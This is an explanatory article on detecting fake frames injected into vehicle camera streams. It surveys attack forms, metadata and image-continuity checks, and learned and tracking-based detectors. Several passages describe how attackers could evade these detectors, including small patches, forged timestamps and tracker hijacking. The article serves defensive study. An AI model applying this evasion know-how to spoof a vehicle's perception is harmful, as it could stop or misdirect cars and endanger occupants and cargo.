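# Detecting injected video frames from image continuity and runs of object detections

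## How does a fake image get into a camera's video stream?

Frame injection means inserting false image data into a video stream between the camera and the system that reads it. A frame is one still image in a video, and a 20 Hz camera sends 20 of them a second. Driver-assistance systems, robots, surveillance systems and identity checks on phones all act on such streams, often with nobody looking at the pictures. A person who can write to the stream can therefore make a machine react to a stop sign or a face that was never in front of the lens. Printing a fake sign or projecting one onto the road is a different attack, because the camera works properly and records what is in the scene. Defenders can look for injected frames using cryptography, the numbers and timestamps sent with the video, or the pictures themselves. Detectors that use only the pictures compare each frame with the one before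 it or follow detected objects over time, and they have the advantage of needing neither a new camera nor a secret key.

### From the sensor to the driving decision

A camera's sensor turns light into a grid of numbers. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) describes work at Tel Aviv University with a Kia Niro whose front camera produces frames of 1,936 by 1,216 pixels. Each pixel takes one byte, so a frame is about 2.35 million bytes. The camera sends each frame uncompressed, row by row, through an Ethernet switch to a central computer that runs experimental driver-assistance software.

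On that computer, a model called an object detector marks each object it finds in a single frame with a box, a label and a confidence score. In a typical self-driving system, a tracker then joins the boxes that seem to belong to the same object across successive frames into a track. Later modules predict where the tracked objects will go, plan how the car should respond, and turn the plan into braking and steering.

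A false object must pass through this whole chain before the car reacts to it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and countermeasures and mapped the conditions under which an error passes from one module to the next. In their scheme, an error in a single frame does not corrupt the tracker, but one that recurs over several frames can, and the tracker may then fill the gaps and output an unbroken track. Their survey excludes attacks over a network, but the modules after the object detector are the same however the false image arrived. According to Peri and Wool, the car must keep detecting a stop sign for between 2.58 and 5.25 seconds, which is 52 to 105 consecutive frames at 20 Hz.

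An attacker can insert a fake image through the link between the camera and the computer. A receiver can verify who sent a piece of data only if the sender attaches something that nobody else could have produced, normally a short code computed from the data with a secret key. Many camera links lack this authentication, so the computer can check only the data's address, format and numbering, all of which another device on the same network can reproduce. Peri and Wool assume that the camera and the computer share no secret, because they want defences that work with the cameras and software already in cars.

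### The attacker Peri and Wool have in mind

The attacker in this scenario wants to make money by stealing the car or robbing its cargo, and so needs it to stop safely. A fake stop sign makes the car's own software do the braking, so the attacker doesn't have to send commands on the CAN bus, the older internal network that carries instructions to the brakes, gears and engine. Those commands would have to get past the filtering gateways that shield the bus in modern cars, and would have to coordinate several control units to stop the car safely in live traffic.

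The attacker first exploits a flaw in a more exposed control unit on the car's internal Ethernet, and from there gets into the path between the camera and the driving computer. The attacker does this without touching the car or placing equipment along the road.

Peri and Wool then set two limits on the attacker. First, the attacker does not have time to intercept the current frame, edit it and pass it on before it is due, but can capture the previous frame, alter parts of it with material prepared in advance and send the result as part of the current frame. Second, the attacker is non-adaptive, which here means able to access the video but not the commands that the driving computer sends to the camera.

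Peri and Wool argue that a car's other sensors will not expose a fake image, because many vehicles follow a "safety first" rule and respond to a confident detection from even one sensor. Also, only a camera can read a red light. Zhang and colleagues are more guarded, holding that an attack gets past combined sensors only when its error dominates the combined result. How much protection a second sensor gives therefore depends on how the manufacturer has weighted it and on what the attacker fakes.

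### Full-frame, stripe and patch injection

Peri and Wool built a tool that makes three kinds of forgery, and the kinds differ in how much of the picture they disturb.

In full-frame injection, the attacker replaces the entire image with a prepared photograph of another place that contains a stop sign or red light. When Peri and Wool ran a standard object detector on such frames, it detected the sign. Anyone watching the video would see the scene jump when the attack starts and jump back when it ends.

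Stripe injection replaces only a horizontal band of the frame, leaving live video above and below it. The camera sends its pixels row by row, so a band of neighbouring rows is a natural unit to overwrite. Peri and Wool found that their object detector recognised the stop sign reliably from a band of 135 rows, roughly a tenth of the frame, and the red light from only 65. Because the band comes from a different photograph, its colours and outlines may not match those of the real scene where the two meet.

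Patch injection removes most of that mismatch. The attacker copies the band from the previous genuine frame, adds only the fake sign or light, and inserts it at the same height in the current frame. The background in the band therefore lags slightly behind the rest of the picture. At 20 Hz, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 70 centimetres between frames. Peri and Wool call the method very stealthy, and in their tests the image-based detectors caught full frames far more readily than patches.

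These forgeries also require increasing skill from the attacker. A naive attacker inserts prepared images without matching them to the live scene, as in full-frame and stripe injection. A consistency-preserving attacker builds false frames from the live video so that they fit the frames around them. Patch injection is a simple form of this, in which the attacker pastes a stock image of a sign into a live frame.

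### Other links and other machines

Peri and Wool attacked a single protocol, GigE Vision, a standard for sending video over Ethernet, but the underlying weakness is much more common. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) describes it in MIPI CSI-2, the interface that usually connects the image sensor to the processor inside phones and cameras. Standard CSI-2 neither encrypts nor authenticates pixel data, so a component placed between the sensor and the processor can supply a fake video feed, which the device will treat as the output of its own camera. The MIPI Alliance (2024), which maintains the interface, has released specifications for protecting automotive image data at the source. Such protection doesn't detect data faked before it is applied. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) showed on a real robot arm that a receiver accepts false camera and joint data as genuine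 if they enter before the signing step.

Cameras in production cars are also open to interference. Park and Kim (2024), in *Field Testing and Detection of Camera Interference for Autonomous Driving*, sent the left camera's images to the front display of a Hyundai Genesis G80. They demonstrated the attack only on the display, but they reason that it would also work on the driving module, which receives its images the same way. Yeo, Garbelini and colleagues, in *AEVisionLab*, built a laboratory copy of a BMW surround-view system from real BMW cameras and control units. Video crosses the system's network in readable form, and someone in its path can alter, delay, block or replace it.

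The time limit in Peri and Wool's model may not hold for every attacker. In the BMW work, Yeo and colleagues used a full workstation wired into the link to modify the video stream in real time, although 30 frames a second leaves only about 33 milliseconds per frame. An attacker confined to a hijacked control unit may well be too slow to do this. The limit is a reasonable guess about the attacker's equipment, but a detector that depends on it could fail against an attacker with a faster computer on the link.

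*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports tests of how false images affect a moving vehicle. The test vehicles are small research models that travel at one to two metres a second and steer by a single camera. The software takes 30 frames a second, keeps the lower half of each, where the road is, and feeds it to a neural network. The network outputs a target point on the road ahead, and a controller converts the point's horizontal position into a steering command.

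Each run had five seconds of normal driving, then eight seconds of attack. In one version, the experimenters replaced the camera image with a synthetic picture of a road before it reached the network. Steering then deviated from its normal value by an average of 0.342 on the vehicle's own scale, compared with 0.018 in runs without an attack. Processing time rose by 9 per cent, but the frame rate fell by only 0.8 per cent, so monitoring the frame rate alone would have given little sign of the attack.

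These figures come from ten trials per attack, with no defences running and an attacker who already had access to the vehicle's software. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the vehicles left their lane. Their result is good evidence that a simple camera-only system will steer by whatever images it receives, but it does not show how hard it is to gain that access in a commercial car.

Frame injection also has uses outside driving. An intruder who loops old footage on a surveillance feed, for example, is injecting frames to hide something real.

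### What a defender can check

A passive defence against injection only observes the video stream, while an active one changes a camera setting unpredictably and checks that the received images show the change. Peri and Wool propose an active defence in which the computer keeps changing the frame width by a few pixels at random, so a forger who does not know the current width is likely to get it wrong.

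Passive detectors can check a video's content or its metadata. Content-based checks examine the pixels, or what an object detector finds in them. For example, a continuity check tests whether a frame differs from the previous one by a normal amount. Metadata checks examine the data that accompanies the picture. Some of this data, such as the frame's dimensions and colour encoding, should never change. Frame numbers should rise one by one, with some tolerance for data lost in transit, and timestamps should advance at the camera's frame rate and agree with an independent clock.

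Such checks work well against a careless forger. In one demonstration, Peri and Wool stopped the camera and repeatedly sent the same fake image, with the correct format and plausible frame numbers but timestamps that started from zero. The format check did not detect the attack. The frame-number check missed the start and detected only the end, when the camera resumed with a number that did not follow the last fake one. It also raised a false alarm over a lost packet. The timestamp check detected both the start and the end, and the independent clock showed that the images were arriving faster than their timestamps implied.

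These checks fail once the attacker copies the expected values, which are all sent unencrypted. The attacker needs to learn the frame's dimensions and colour format only once, and cars of the same model may well share them. Frame numbers and timestamps take a little more work, since the attacker has to listen to the live stream and continue its sequence throughout the attack. An attacker who replaces only a stripe or patch of the image has even less to forge, because the genuine camera still supplies the metadata for the whole frame. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the same weakness by forging the timestamps on genuine sensor data. The software that pairs camera frames with laser scans kept matching them because it compares only the timestamps. Correct metadata therefore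 doesn't prove that a frame came from the camera.

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of genuine frames, or pairs of frames, that it flags. Its misdetection rate is the share of injected frames, or pairs, that it fails to flag. Park and Kim trained a neural network on the lengths of successive data packets and reported a false alarm rate of 1.37 per cent and a misdetection rate of 1.93 per cent, counted over windows of 255 packets rather than over frames. Their attack mixed the traffic of two cameras, which disturbs the usual pattern of lengths. They did not test an attacker who replaces all of the front camera's video and compresses the substitute in the same way, which might make the pattern look much more normal.

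Most detectors compute a score and raise a flag when it crosses a threshold, so adjusting the threshold to lower one error rate raises the other. A strict threshold catches more forgeries but also flags more genuine frames. The detection error tradeoff (DET) curve plots the misdetection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. A good detector's curve runs close to the corner where both rates are zero. The curve of a detector that guesses at random is the straight line on which the two rates add up to one. For example, if such a detector flags 30 per cent of all frames, it will miss 70 per cent of the injected ones.

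For a car, the useful part of the curve is at very low false alarm rates. A 20 Hz camera produces 72,000 frames an hour, nearly all of them genuine, so a 1 per cent false alarm rate means about 720 false flags an hour. A system could wait for several flags in succession before reacting, but it would then respond more slowly. The misdetection rate also needs careful interpretation. An attack that must last 52 frames gives the detector 52 chances to catch it, but successive forged frames look much alike, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the next.

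## How does a detector measure whether one frame follows from the last?

In their continuity checks, Peri and Wool assume that the picture in genuine video always changes a little from one frame to the next, but never much, because frames at 20 Hz are only a twentieth of a second apart. Two consecutive frames are therefore suspicious if they are too alike or too different. Peri and Wool test for too little change with the mean squared difference between pixels. To test for too much change, they compare the colours of the two frames and, separately, track small details from one frame to the next.

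### A method from film and television

Software that indexes films and television programmes already uses measures of this kind to find where one shot, an unbroken sequence of frames from one camera, ends and the next begins. This task is called shot transition detection. *Constrained speaker diarization of TV series based on visual patterns* (2018) describes software that works out who is speaking in a television series. It treats any difference above a threshold between two neighbouring images as a cut. A full-frame injection causes the same kind of abrupt change.

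*Shot boundary detection method based on a new extensive dataset* (2021) lists colour histograms, object outlines, geometric transformations and motion vectors among the most popular features for comparing frames. Outlines depend less on lighting, and they remove some of the false alarms that moving cameras and objects cause. Combining features improves accuracy but takes longer to compute, which matters more in a moving car than in a film archive.

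Developers can also fix a threshold in advance, as Peri and Wool do, train a model to separate cuts from ordinary changes, or adapt the threshold to the current scene. The video search system presented in *Rekall* (2019) includes a shot query with an adaptive threshold. The query measures how much the colour histogram changes between neighbouring frames across a large window, then picks out changes at least 2.5 standard deviations above the window's average. Such a threshold would be lower on an empty motorway than in a busy street.

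Some techniques from film software are risky in a security tool. The query in *Rekall* also removes any transition within 10 frames of another, which is reasonable for films, where few shots are that short. But an injection of fewer than 10 frames produces two jumps close together, and this rule could discard both. Film software can also wait for later frames before locating a cut, whereas a detector in a car has to decide before the false image affects the brakes.

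### Mean squared difference: catching a repeated image

The mean squared difference, usually abbreviated to MSE for "mean squared error", compares two frames pixel by pixel:

MSE = (1/N) Σₚ (Iₜ[p] − Iₜ₋₁[p])²

Here N is the number of pixels, Iₜ[p] is the value of pixel p in the current frame, and Iₜ₋₁[p] is its value in the previous frame. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 100, 102, 98 and 150, which become 101, 102, 97 and 152 in the next frame. The differences are 1, 0, −1 and 2. Their squares add up to 6, so the MSE is 1.5. If an attacker sends the same image twice, every difference is zero and so is the MSE.

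Peri and Wool set a lower threshold on this measure and flag a pair of frames when the MSE falls below it. The check can work even when the car is parked, because an image sensor adds slight random noise to every picture. If the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels and changes independently from frame to frame, two pictures of a motionless scene will have an MSE of about 8. The threshold can be set anywhere between zero and that value.

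The margin is less certain for compressed video. Compression tends to smooth out noise and can copy unchanged areas from one frame to the next, so genuine frames of a still scene may be almost identical. Peri and Wool's camera avoids this problem by sending uncompressed frames, but an attacker could still pass the check by adding faint noise to each copy of the image.

An upper threshold on the same measure would be much less useful in a car. MSE compares pixels at the same position in each frame, and the car's movement shifts everything in view. If a white lane marking moves onto a pixel that previously showed dark road, the pixel's value may go from 60 to 200, which adds 19,600 to the sum of squares. A bump or a sharp turn does this to thousands of pixels at once. A detector that looks for excessive change therefore needs a measure that tolerates ordinary motion.

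### Colour histograms: catching a different scene

A histogram records how much of each colour a picture contains, but not where the colour is. If a blue car moves a few pixels to the left between frames, the picture still contains the same amount of blue, so the histogram hardly changes. A photograph of another street will usually have a different mix of colours, so its histogram will differ too.

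Peri and Wool convert each frame to hue, saturation and value. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, saturation is its distance from grey, and value is its brightness. They discard value so that changes in lighting have less effect. They then divide hue into 50 ranges of 7.2 degrees each and saturation into 60 ranges, and count the pixels in each of the resulting 3,000 bins.

To compare two histograms, Peri and Wool use the Bhattacharyya distance, as implemented in the open-source image-processing library OpenCV. Huamán, in *Histogram Comparison*, a tutorial for the library, gives a general formula that also works on raw pixel counts. If each bin holds a share of the pixels, so that the shares in a histogram add up to one, the formula becomes:

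d = √(1 − Σₖ √(h₁(k) · h₂(k)))

Here h₁(k) and h₂(k) are the shares of the two frames' pixels that fall into bin k. If the histograms are identical, each square root equals the bin's share, so the sum is one and the distance is zero. If the frames have no colours in common, every product is zero and the distance is one. The detector flags a pair of frames when the distance exceeds a threshold.

In an example with four bins instead of 3,000, the previous frame is 50 per cent grey, 30 per cent blue, 15 per cent green and 5 per cent red, and the next genuine frame is 48, 31, 16 and 5 per cent. Multiplying each colour's two shares and taking the square root gives about 0.490, 0.305, 0.155 and 0.050. Before rounding, these add up to 0.99978, which is 0.00022 short of 1. The distance is the square root of 0.00022, or about 0.015. The table compares this with two forged frames.

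| Current frame | Grey | Blue | Green | Red | Distance from previous frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next genuine frame | 0.480 | 0.310 | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Unrelated image | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.42 |
| Genuine frame with a red patch over 1% of it | 0.475 | 0.307 | 0.158 | 0.060 | 0.021 |

The unrelated image is about 28 times as far from the previous frame as the genuine one, so almost any sensible threshold will catch it. The patch raises the distance only from 0.015 to 0.021. To catch the patch, the threshold would have to be between those two numbers, and a passing lorry could easily raise a genuine frame's distance above that.

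A patch could realistically cover one per cent of the frame. Peri and Wool needed a band 135 rows tall for the stop sign, and a square of that height would cover about 0.8 per cent of their frame.

The distance also depends on how much the patch contrasts with the scene. The example scene already contained some red. If it had contained none, and the rest of the frame had stayed the same, the red patch would have produced a distance of about 0.07, which is still small. A bright red sign is therefore easier to detect in a grey street than in front of a red shopfront.

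The formula also limits how much a partial forgery can increase the distance. If an attacker replaces a share f of the pixels, the untouched pixels contribute at least 1 − f to the sum, so the replacement can add at most √f to the distance. For a band of 135 rows in a frame of 1,216, that is about 0.33. On their own recordings, Peri and Wool could use any threshold from 0.35 to 0.45 to separate full-frame stop-sign injections from genuine pairs. Thresholds that high would miss a stripe of this size unless ordinary change between the frames added enough to the distance. Detecting such stripes requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

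With the same 50 by 60 bins, the distance between one of Huamán's sample photographs and its own lower half is 0.24. The distances between that photograph and two others with very different lighting are 0.68 and 0.87. Lighting can change a surface's hue and saturation as well as its brightness, so discarding brightness does not make the histogram immune to lighting.

Two different pictures can also have the same histogram. To reduce this risk, the software in *Constrained speaker diarization of TV series based on visual patterns* splits each image into 30 blocks and compares the histograms block by block. This would also make a small patch stand out more. A patch that covers 1 per cent of the frame covers 30 per cent of a block if it falls entirely inside that block. With the colours in the example above, the distance for that block would be about 0.28.

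In a moving car, however, blocks would also make false alarms more likely. A pedestrian or a passing van can fill a block within a few frames, which would raise the distance between genuine frames too, and any of the 30 blocks could trigger a false alarm on every pair of frames. Peri and Wool did not test a version with blocks.

### Optical flow: following corners from frame to frame

A third measure checks whether the details of one frame reappear in the next. Optical flow is the apparent movement of points between two frames. According to the OpenCV tutorial supplied with Debian Linux, it assumes that a point on an object keeps the same brightness from one frame to the next and that neighbouring pixels move alike.

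For small movements, the first assumption leads to an equation for each pixel:

Iₓ·u + I_y·v + Iₜ = 0

Here u and v are the pixel's horizontal and vertical movement. Iₓ and I_y are the rates at which brightness changes across and down the picture, and Iₜ is the change in brightness at a fixed position between the frames. If the picture gets brighter by 10 levels per pixel towards the right and the whole pattern moves one pixel right, the brightness at any fixed position falls by 10, and the equation balances: 10 × 1 − 10 = 0.

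One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the Lucas-Kanade method uses the second assumption. It treats all the pixels in a small window as having the same u and v, and finds the values that best fit all their equations. OpenCV's default window is 21 by 21 pixels, which gives 441 equations.

The method needs a window with enough detail. A window on a blank wall looks the same wherever it moves, and one on a straight edge looks the same if it slides along the edge. At a corner, movement in any direction changes what the window shows. Peri and Wool therefore first run the Shi-Tomasi corner detector to choose the points to follow.

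The equation holds only for small movements, so the software starts with shrunken copies of both frames, where large movements become small. It then refines the answer on larger copies.

After finding where a point has gone, the software compares the small patch of picture around its old position with the patch around its new one. According to OpenCV's *Object Tracking*, the standard matching error is the average absolute difference between the two patches:

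e = (1/n) Σ |old patch − new patch|

Here n is the number of pixels in the window. The measure suits a moving camera much better than MSE because the error does not depend directly on how far the point moved. A road sign that shifts by 12 pixels as the car passes will have a small error if it looks the same in both places.

When the scene changes completely, most corners of the previous frame have no counterpart in the current one. The software either matches them to something that looks different, with a large error, or fails to find a match. When it finds no match, OpenCV leaves the error undefined and reports the failure separately. A detector that only averaged the available errors would ignore the lost points, which may be the best evidence of a forgery. Peri and Wool count both large errors and missing matches as signs of an abnormal stream.

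Small forgeries are also hard to detect with this measure. Suppose a detector follows 200 corners with an average error of 4 brightness levels, and a fake sign appears over four of them and raises their errors to 60. The overall average rises only to about 5.1. Genuine events can easily raise it more. Motion blur makes corners look different, a passing car hides them, and the sudden glare at the end of a tunnel breaks the assumption of constant brightness.

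### Why the alarm sounds at the start and the end

The histogram and optical-flow checks have an upper threshold, so they respond to a jump between two frames. An insertion creates two jumps, one where the false frames begin and one where the genuine frames resume. In between, the detector compares false frames with each other, and these may have no jumps between them.

| Previous frame | Current frame | Lower threshold (MSE) | Upper threshold (histogram, optical flow) |
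|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Genuine | No flag | No flag |
| Genuine | False, from another scene | No flag | Flag |
| False | The same image again | Flag | No flag |
| False | The next frame of a false video | No flag | No flag |
| False | Genuine | No flag | Flag |

When Peri and Wool demonstrated an attack with a single repeated image, the MSE detector raised an alert throughout because all the false frames were identical. The histogram and optical-flow detectors raised alerts only when the false picture appeared and when the real one returned. An attacker who sent a moving video of another road would also escape the MSE check, leaving only those two transitions to detect.

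Suppose the insertion lasts for 52 frames, the shortest run that Peri and Wool expect to stop a car. Then 53 pairs of consecutive frames include at least one false frame, and an upper-threshold detector working as intended flags only two of them. Its misdetection rate is zero if the tester counts only the pairs at the start of an insertion, but 96 per cent if the tester counts all 53.

A car cannot reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row, because an upper-threshold check normally raises only one before the attack ends. The car has to act on that single flag and keep treating the camera as unreliable, even though the following frames look normal. If the check misses the first jump, the next flag comes when the genuine video returns, by which time the car may have stopped. An attacker who is already supplying the video when the detector starts up causes no first jump.

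A detector could extend the alarm by saving the last frame from before the jump and comparing each new frame with it. *Constrained speaker diarization of TV series based on visual patterns* uses a similar comparison, with a second similarity threshold, to detect when a television scene returns to an earlier shot. But a car moving at 50 km/h covers about 36 metres in the 2.58 seconds that the shortest attack lasts, so by the end of the attack even real frames may no longer resemble the saved one.

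### Learned comparisons

The measures described so far treat changes of the same size alike, whatever caused them. A neural network trained on driving video can in principle learn to distinguish normal changes, such as the view shifting sideways at a bend in the road, from changes that should not happen, such as a sudden swap to a different street.

Researchers came to this idea by way of simpler comparisons. Lagraa, Cailac and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time attack detection on robot cameras*, studied a self-driving car whose software used the Robot Operating System, a common framework that at the time did not protect the messages between a robot's components. They turned the video into a series of similarity scores between successive frames and looked for abnormal values in the series. Besides MSE and colour histograms, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which multiplies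 three terms:

SSIM = brightness term × contrast term × structure term

SSIM's brightness term compares the average brightness of the two pictures, and its contrast term compares how widely each picture's pixels vary around its own average. The structure term measures whether the same places are light or dark in both. SSIM equals one only for identical pictures. If every pixel becomes 20 levels brighter, only the brightness term changes, but MSE rises to 400 even though the objects in the picture have stayed the same.

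Lagraa and colleagues drew up ten attack scenarios, several of which are frame injections. They inserted a black image, a white image and an image from earlier in the drive, and they repeated a single image over several frames. Other scenarios altered the real image by blurring it, covering a car or a traffic light with a black rectangle, or changing a red light to green.

In *Intrusion detection on robot cameras using spatio-temporal autoencoders*, the same group (Amrouche, Lagraa and colleagues) then replaced the direct comparison of frames with a neural network trained to compress a sequence of frames and rebuild it. The network becomes good at rebuilding video like its training data, so a large difference between a frame and its rebuilt version suggests that something is wrong. They tested it on video from self-driving cars and reported better results than earlier methods.

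#### EVENT: predicting the next frame

A network that rebuilds a frame takes that frame as input, so it might reproduce a forgery too faithfully. *EVENT* (Aivatoglou, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by predicting each frame before it arrives. Its network takes the five previous frames, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and predicts the next one. The detector then compares the prediction with the frame that arrives, and treats a high MSE or a low SSIM as suspicious.

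The network has three layers that combine convolution, which picks out local patterns in an image, with a memory that carries information from one frame to the next. A final layer produces the picture, and the whole network has 742,465 adjustable parameters. Aivatoglou and colleagues trained it on video from a car's rear camera, recorded in Chinese cities at two frames a second. For each test recording, they used a tenth of the images to set the thresholds.

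EVENT was tested on video streams with frames inserted at random points. The inserted frames were black, white, a random colour, or genuine frames from earlier in the recording.

| Recording | Frames per second | Genuine frames flagged | Black, white and random frames caught | Earlier frames caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, rear camera | 2 | 71 of 1,350 (5.3%) | 56 of 56 | 16 of 19 |
| Car, front camera | 6 | 221 of 1,800 (12.3%) | 45 of 45 | 16 of 16 |
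| Tram, camera facing the track | 10 | 124 of 265 (46.8%) | 59 of 59 | 13 of 13 |

The detector caught nearly all the false frames but also flagged many genuine ones. On the rear-camera recording, which most resembled its training data, it raised a false alarm about every ten seconds. Aivatoglou and colleagues suggest that the part of the journey they used to set the thresholds may not have represented the rest. On the tram, the detector caught every false frame but also flagged almost half of the genuine ones, so its perfect score there is weak evidence that it can tell them apart.

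The false frames were also fairly easy to spot. An attacker who wants to stop a car would not send a plain white image, because a driver-assistance system has no reason to stop for one. The earlier frames came from 150 frames back, which is 75 seconds at two frames a second and 15 seconds at ten. Aivatoglou and colleagues tried various intervals and chose 150 frames because it worked well on all three recordings. On the rear-camera recording, frames from less than 12.5 seconds back were hard to tell from the current view, especially when the car had stopped at traffic lights.

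Like the simpler checks, EVENT probably misses false frames in the middle of a long attack. After five false frames, its input is entirely false, so it will predict the next frame of the false scene. If the false video is smooth, the prediction may well match the frame that arrives. When the real picture returns, the detector may flag several genuine frames in a row, until the last false frame has left its input. Aivatoglou and colleagues scattered their false frames through the recording and did not report separate results for long runs.

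The low resolution also makes small forgeries hard to see. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, like those in the training data, each of the 64 columns covers 30 original pixels. A fake sign 60 pixels across would be two pixels wide in the picture the network compares, and EVENT's tests included no patches that small. The low resolution speeds up the detector, which took about 43 milliseconds per frame. That is just fast enough for a camera that sends 20 frames a second but too slow for one that sends 30.

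#### AdvIT: comparing what a model sees

An earlier method, *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019), compares a model's interpretation of the frames instead of their pixels. It is designed to detect adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image's pixels that an attacker calculates to mislead a particular model. A person may not notice these changes, so a colour histogram is unlikely to help.

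AdvIT first estimates the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one. It then moves the earlier frame's pixels along that flow, adding a little random noise, to build a "pseudo frame" that should look like the current frame. It runs the same model on both frames and compares the results. If the current frame is genuine, the model should give much the same answer for both. If the current frame contains a perturbation, the answers should differ, because a perturbation works only when its pixels are arranged precisely and the pseudo frame does not preserve that arrangement.

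For object detection, AdvIT matches each box that the model finds in the pseudo frame with the box in the current frame that overlaps it most. It scores each pair by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score one and boxes that do not overlap score zero. AdvIT averages these scores and treats a low average as a sign of attack.

Xiao and colleagues reported detection rates above 95 per cent across tasks that included object detection and labelling every pixel in a street scene. They measured performance by the area under a curve, on which 100 per cent means perfect separation and 50 per cent means guessing. With one earlier frame to compare against, the figure for object detection fell from 98.3 per cent when the attacker could change pixels by up to 2 levels out of 255 to 83.5 per cent for changes of up to 32. With five earlier frames, it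 was still 95 per cent at the higher limit. The check took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds. In 0.4 seconds, a 20 Hz camera would send eight more frames before the check finished.

None of these tests involved an inserted image, and the box comparison is badly suited to detecting an added object. Suppose the previous frame contains four cars and the attacker adds a stop sign to the current one. The pseudo frame comes from the previous frame, so it has four boxes, each with a close match in the current frame. AdvIT averages only over the boxes in the pseudo frame, so it never scores the stop sign. The score would fall when the sign disappeared, because the pseudo frame would then contain a sign with no match. A developer could fix this by comparing the boxes in both directions.

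#### AD²: several cameras at once

The most recent of these detectors adds a comparison between cameras. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlapping views of the left, centre and right cameras on a simulated car. For each decision, the detector receives the three current images and the three from the previous time step, a twentieth of a second earlier.

A small image network first reduces each picture to a list of 64 numbers. A transformer, a type of network that can weigh every item in its input against every other, then looks for inconsistencies between the cameras. A second transformer does the same for the two time steps. The last stage classifies the current images as normal or as one of three kinds of attack. The complete network has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics card.

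The three attacks alter the picture without replacing it. One blurs the image, as sound waves can by shaking a camera's stabiliser. Another slightly changes pixels so that an object detector reports objects that are not there. The third adds coloured strips like those that electromagnetic interference can cause. Sahu and colleagues trained their detector on 11,210 examples and tested it on 4,450 from a different route in the same driving simulator. It classified every test example correctly.

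Unlike an upper-threshold check, AD² can recognise an attack in progress. Its training data included pairs in which both images were under attack, so it could learn what each disturbance looks like and did not have to rely on a jump between images. But the perfect score applies only to those three disturbances. An inserted photograph of a real stop sign need not contain any blur, strips or calculated perturbation, and Sahu and colleagues did not test one. They also tried methods that learn only from normal images, which would suit an unfamiliar attack better. These methods distinguished blurred images from normal ones, but not images with ghost objects.

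Comparing the cameras' views could still help detect frame injection. If an attacker replaces the centre camera's view with another street, its edges will no longer match the neighbouring views, and the mismatch will last as long as the false video does. This would give a detector evidence in the middle of an attack, when comparisons over time find nothing unusual. A small patch in the part of the picture that only one camera sees would cause no such mismatch. In the tests of AD², the disturbances affected all three cameras together, so the results do not show how well the detector would notice a mismatch between one camera and the others.

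## What can the number of consecutive detections reveal?

Comparing neighbouring frames can give evidence of an insertion where it begins and ends, but usually not in between. The fake object has to stay in the video for as long as the attacker wants the car to react to it. A detector can therefore track objects instead of comparing whole frames, and check whether each one appears, stays and leaves as a real object would. The simplest such check counts how many frames the object stays.

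### Runs and tracks

An object's run length is the number of consecutive frames in which the object detector finds it. If the detector finds a stop sign in frames 101 to 108 but not in frame 100 or 109, the run length is eight frames, or 0.4 seconds at 20 frames per second.

Real objects rarely produce an unbroken run of detections, because detectors miss them in some frames. If a detector finds a real sign in 95 per cent of frames and its misses are independent, its runs will last 20 frames on average. The chance of 52 detections in a row from any given frame is 7 per cent. Anyone who counts runs has to decide whether one missed frame ends a run.

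*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how trackers usually match new detections to the objects they are already following. For each object, the tracker keeps an estimate of position and velocity in a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object will be in the next frame and then corrects the prediction with the new detection. To match detections to objects, the tracker measures how much each newly detected box overlaps each predicted one and chooses the best overall pairing.

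Two thresholds control when a track begins and ends. The hit count, H, is the number of consecutive frames in which the detector must find a new object before the tracker creates a track for it. The reserved age, R, is the number of frames without a matching detection after which the tracker deletes the track. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second, or 4 and 40 frames at 20 frames a second.

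With these settings, a fake sign shown in only four frames of a 20 Hz video can produce a track that lasts another 40 frames. If the car's software acts on tracks without a recent detection, an attacker could maintain a track by showing the sign again every second or so. A run-length check should therefore count actual detections and separately record how many frames the tracker has filled in.

Jia and colleagues built an attack that exploits this gap-filling. A calculated pattern on a car makes the object detector miss the car and report a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the car's existing track and calculates that the car is moving sideways. After the detections return to normal, the track can continue in the wrong direction until it reaches the reserved age, and the real car has no track until its detections reach the hit count again. A parked car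 could seem to pull out in front of the victim for two seconds.

On 20 clips chosen from a sample of 100 driving videos, this attack needed two to three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, while attacks aimed only at the object detector succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. The attack appears in the record of detections as a slight shift in a box for a few frames or a short gap, and both are common in genuine video.

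Some trackers estimate the probability that an object exists instead of only counting frames. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes tests with Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in which a tilted mirror made a laser scanner report a car that was not there. The tracker raised the phantom's existence probability to nearly 1, and the vehicle stopped in every attack. As the vehicle drew closer, the visible part of the phantom shrank and its score as a car fell below 0.35. The tracker then deleted the track, although every scan still contained 104 to 278 false points. In one case, a short new track labelled as a pedestrian followed. These tests used a laser scanner, but a count of camera detections could also be interrupted if it restarted whenever an object's label changed.

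### Which runs look wrong

A fake object may last only a few frames, or it may disappear and return within a moment. It may also appear at full size in the middle of the picture and later disappear from the same place. A real sign is usually first detected as a small box in the distance and leaves over the edge of the frame as the car passes.

All of these patterns can also occur in genuine video. A lorry can pull away and reveal a full-size sign, and another can hide it a second later. Traffic lights are especially difficult because a real red light appears at full size when the signal changes and vanishes when it turns green, so a rule against sudden appearances would repeatedly flag ordinary junctions. The system would have to track the whole signal, whatever colour it shows, to distinguish a change of light from the sudden appearance of a new object.

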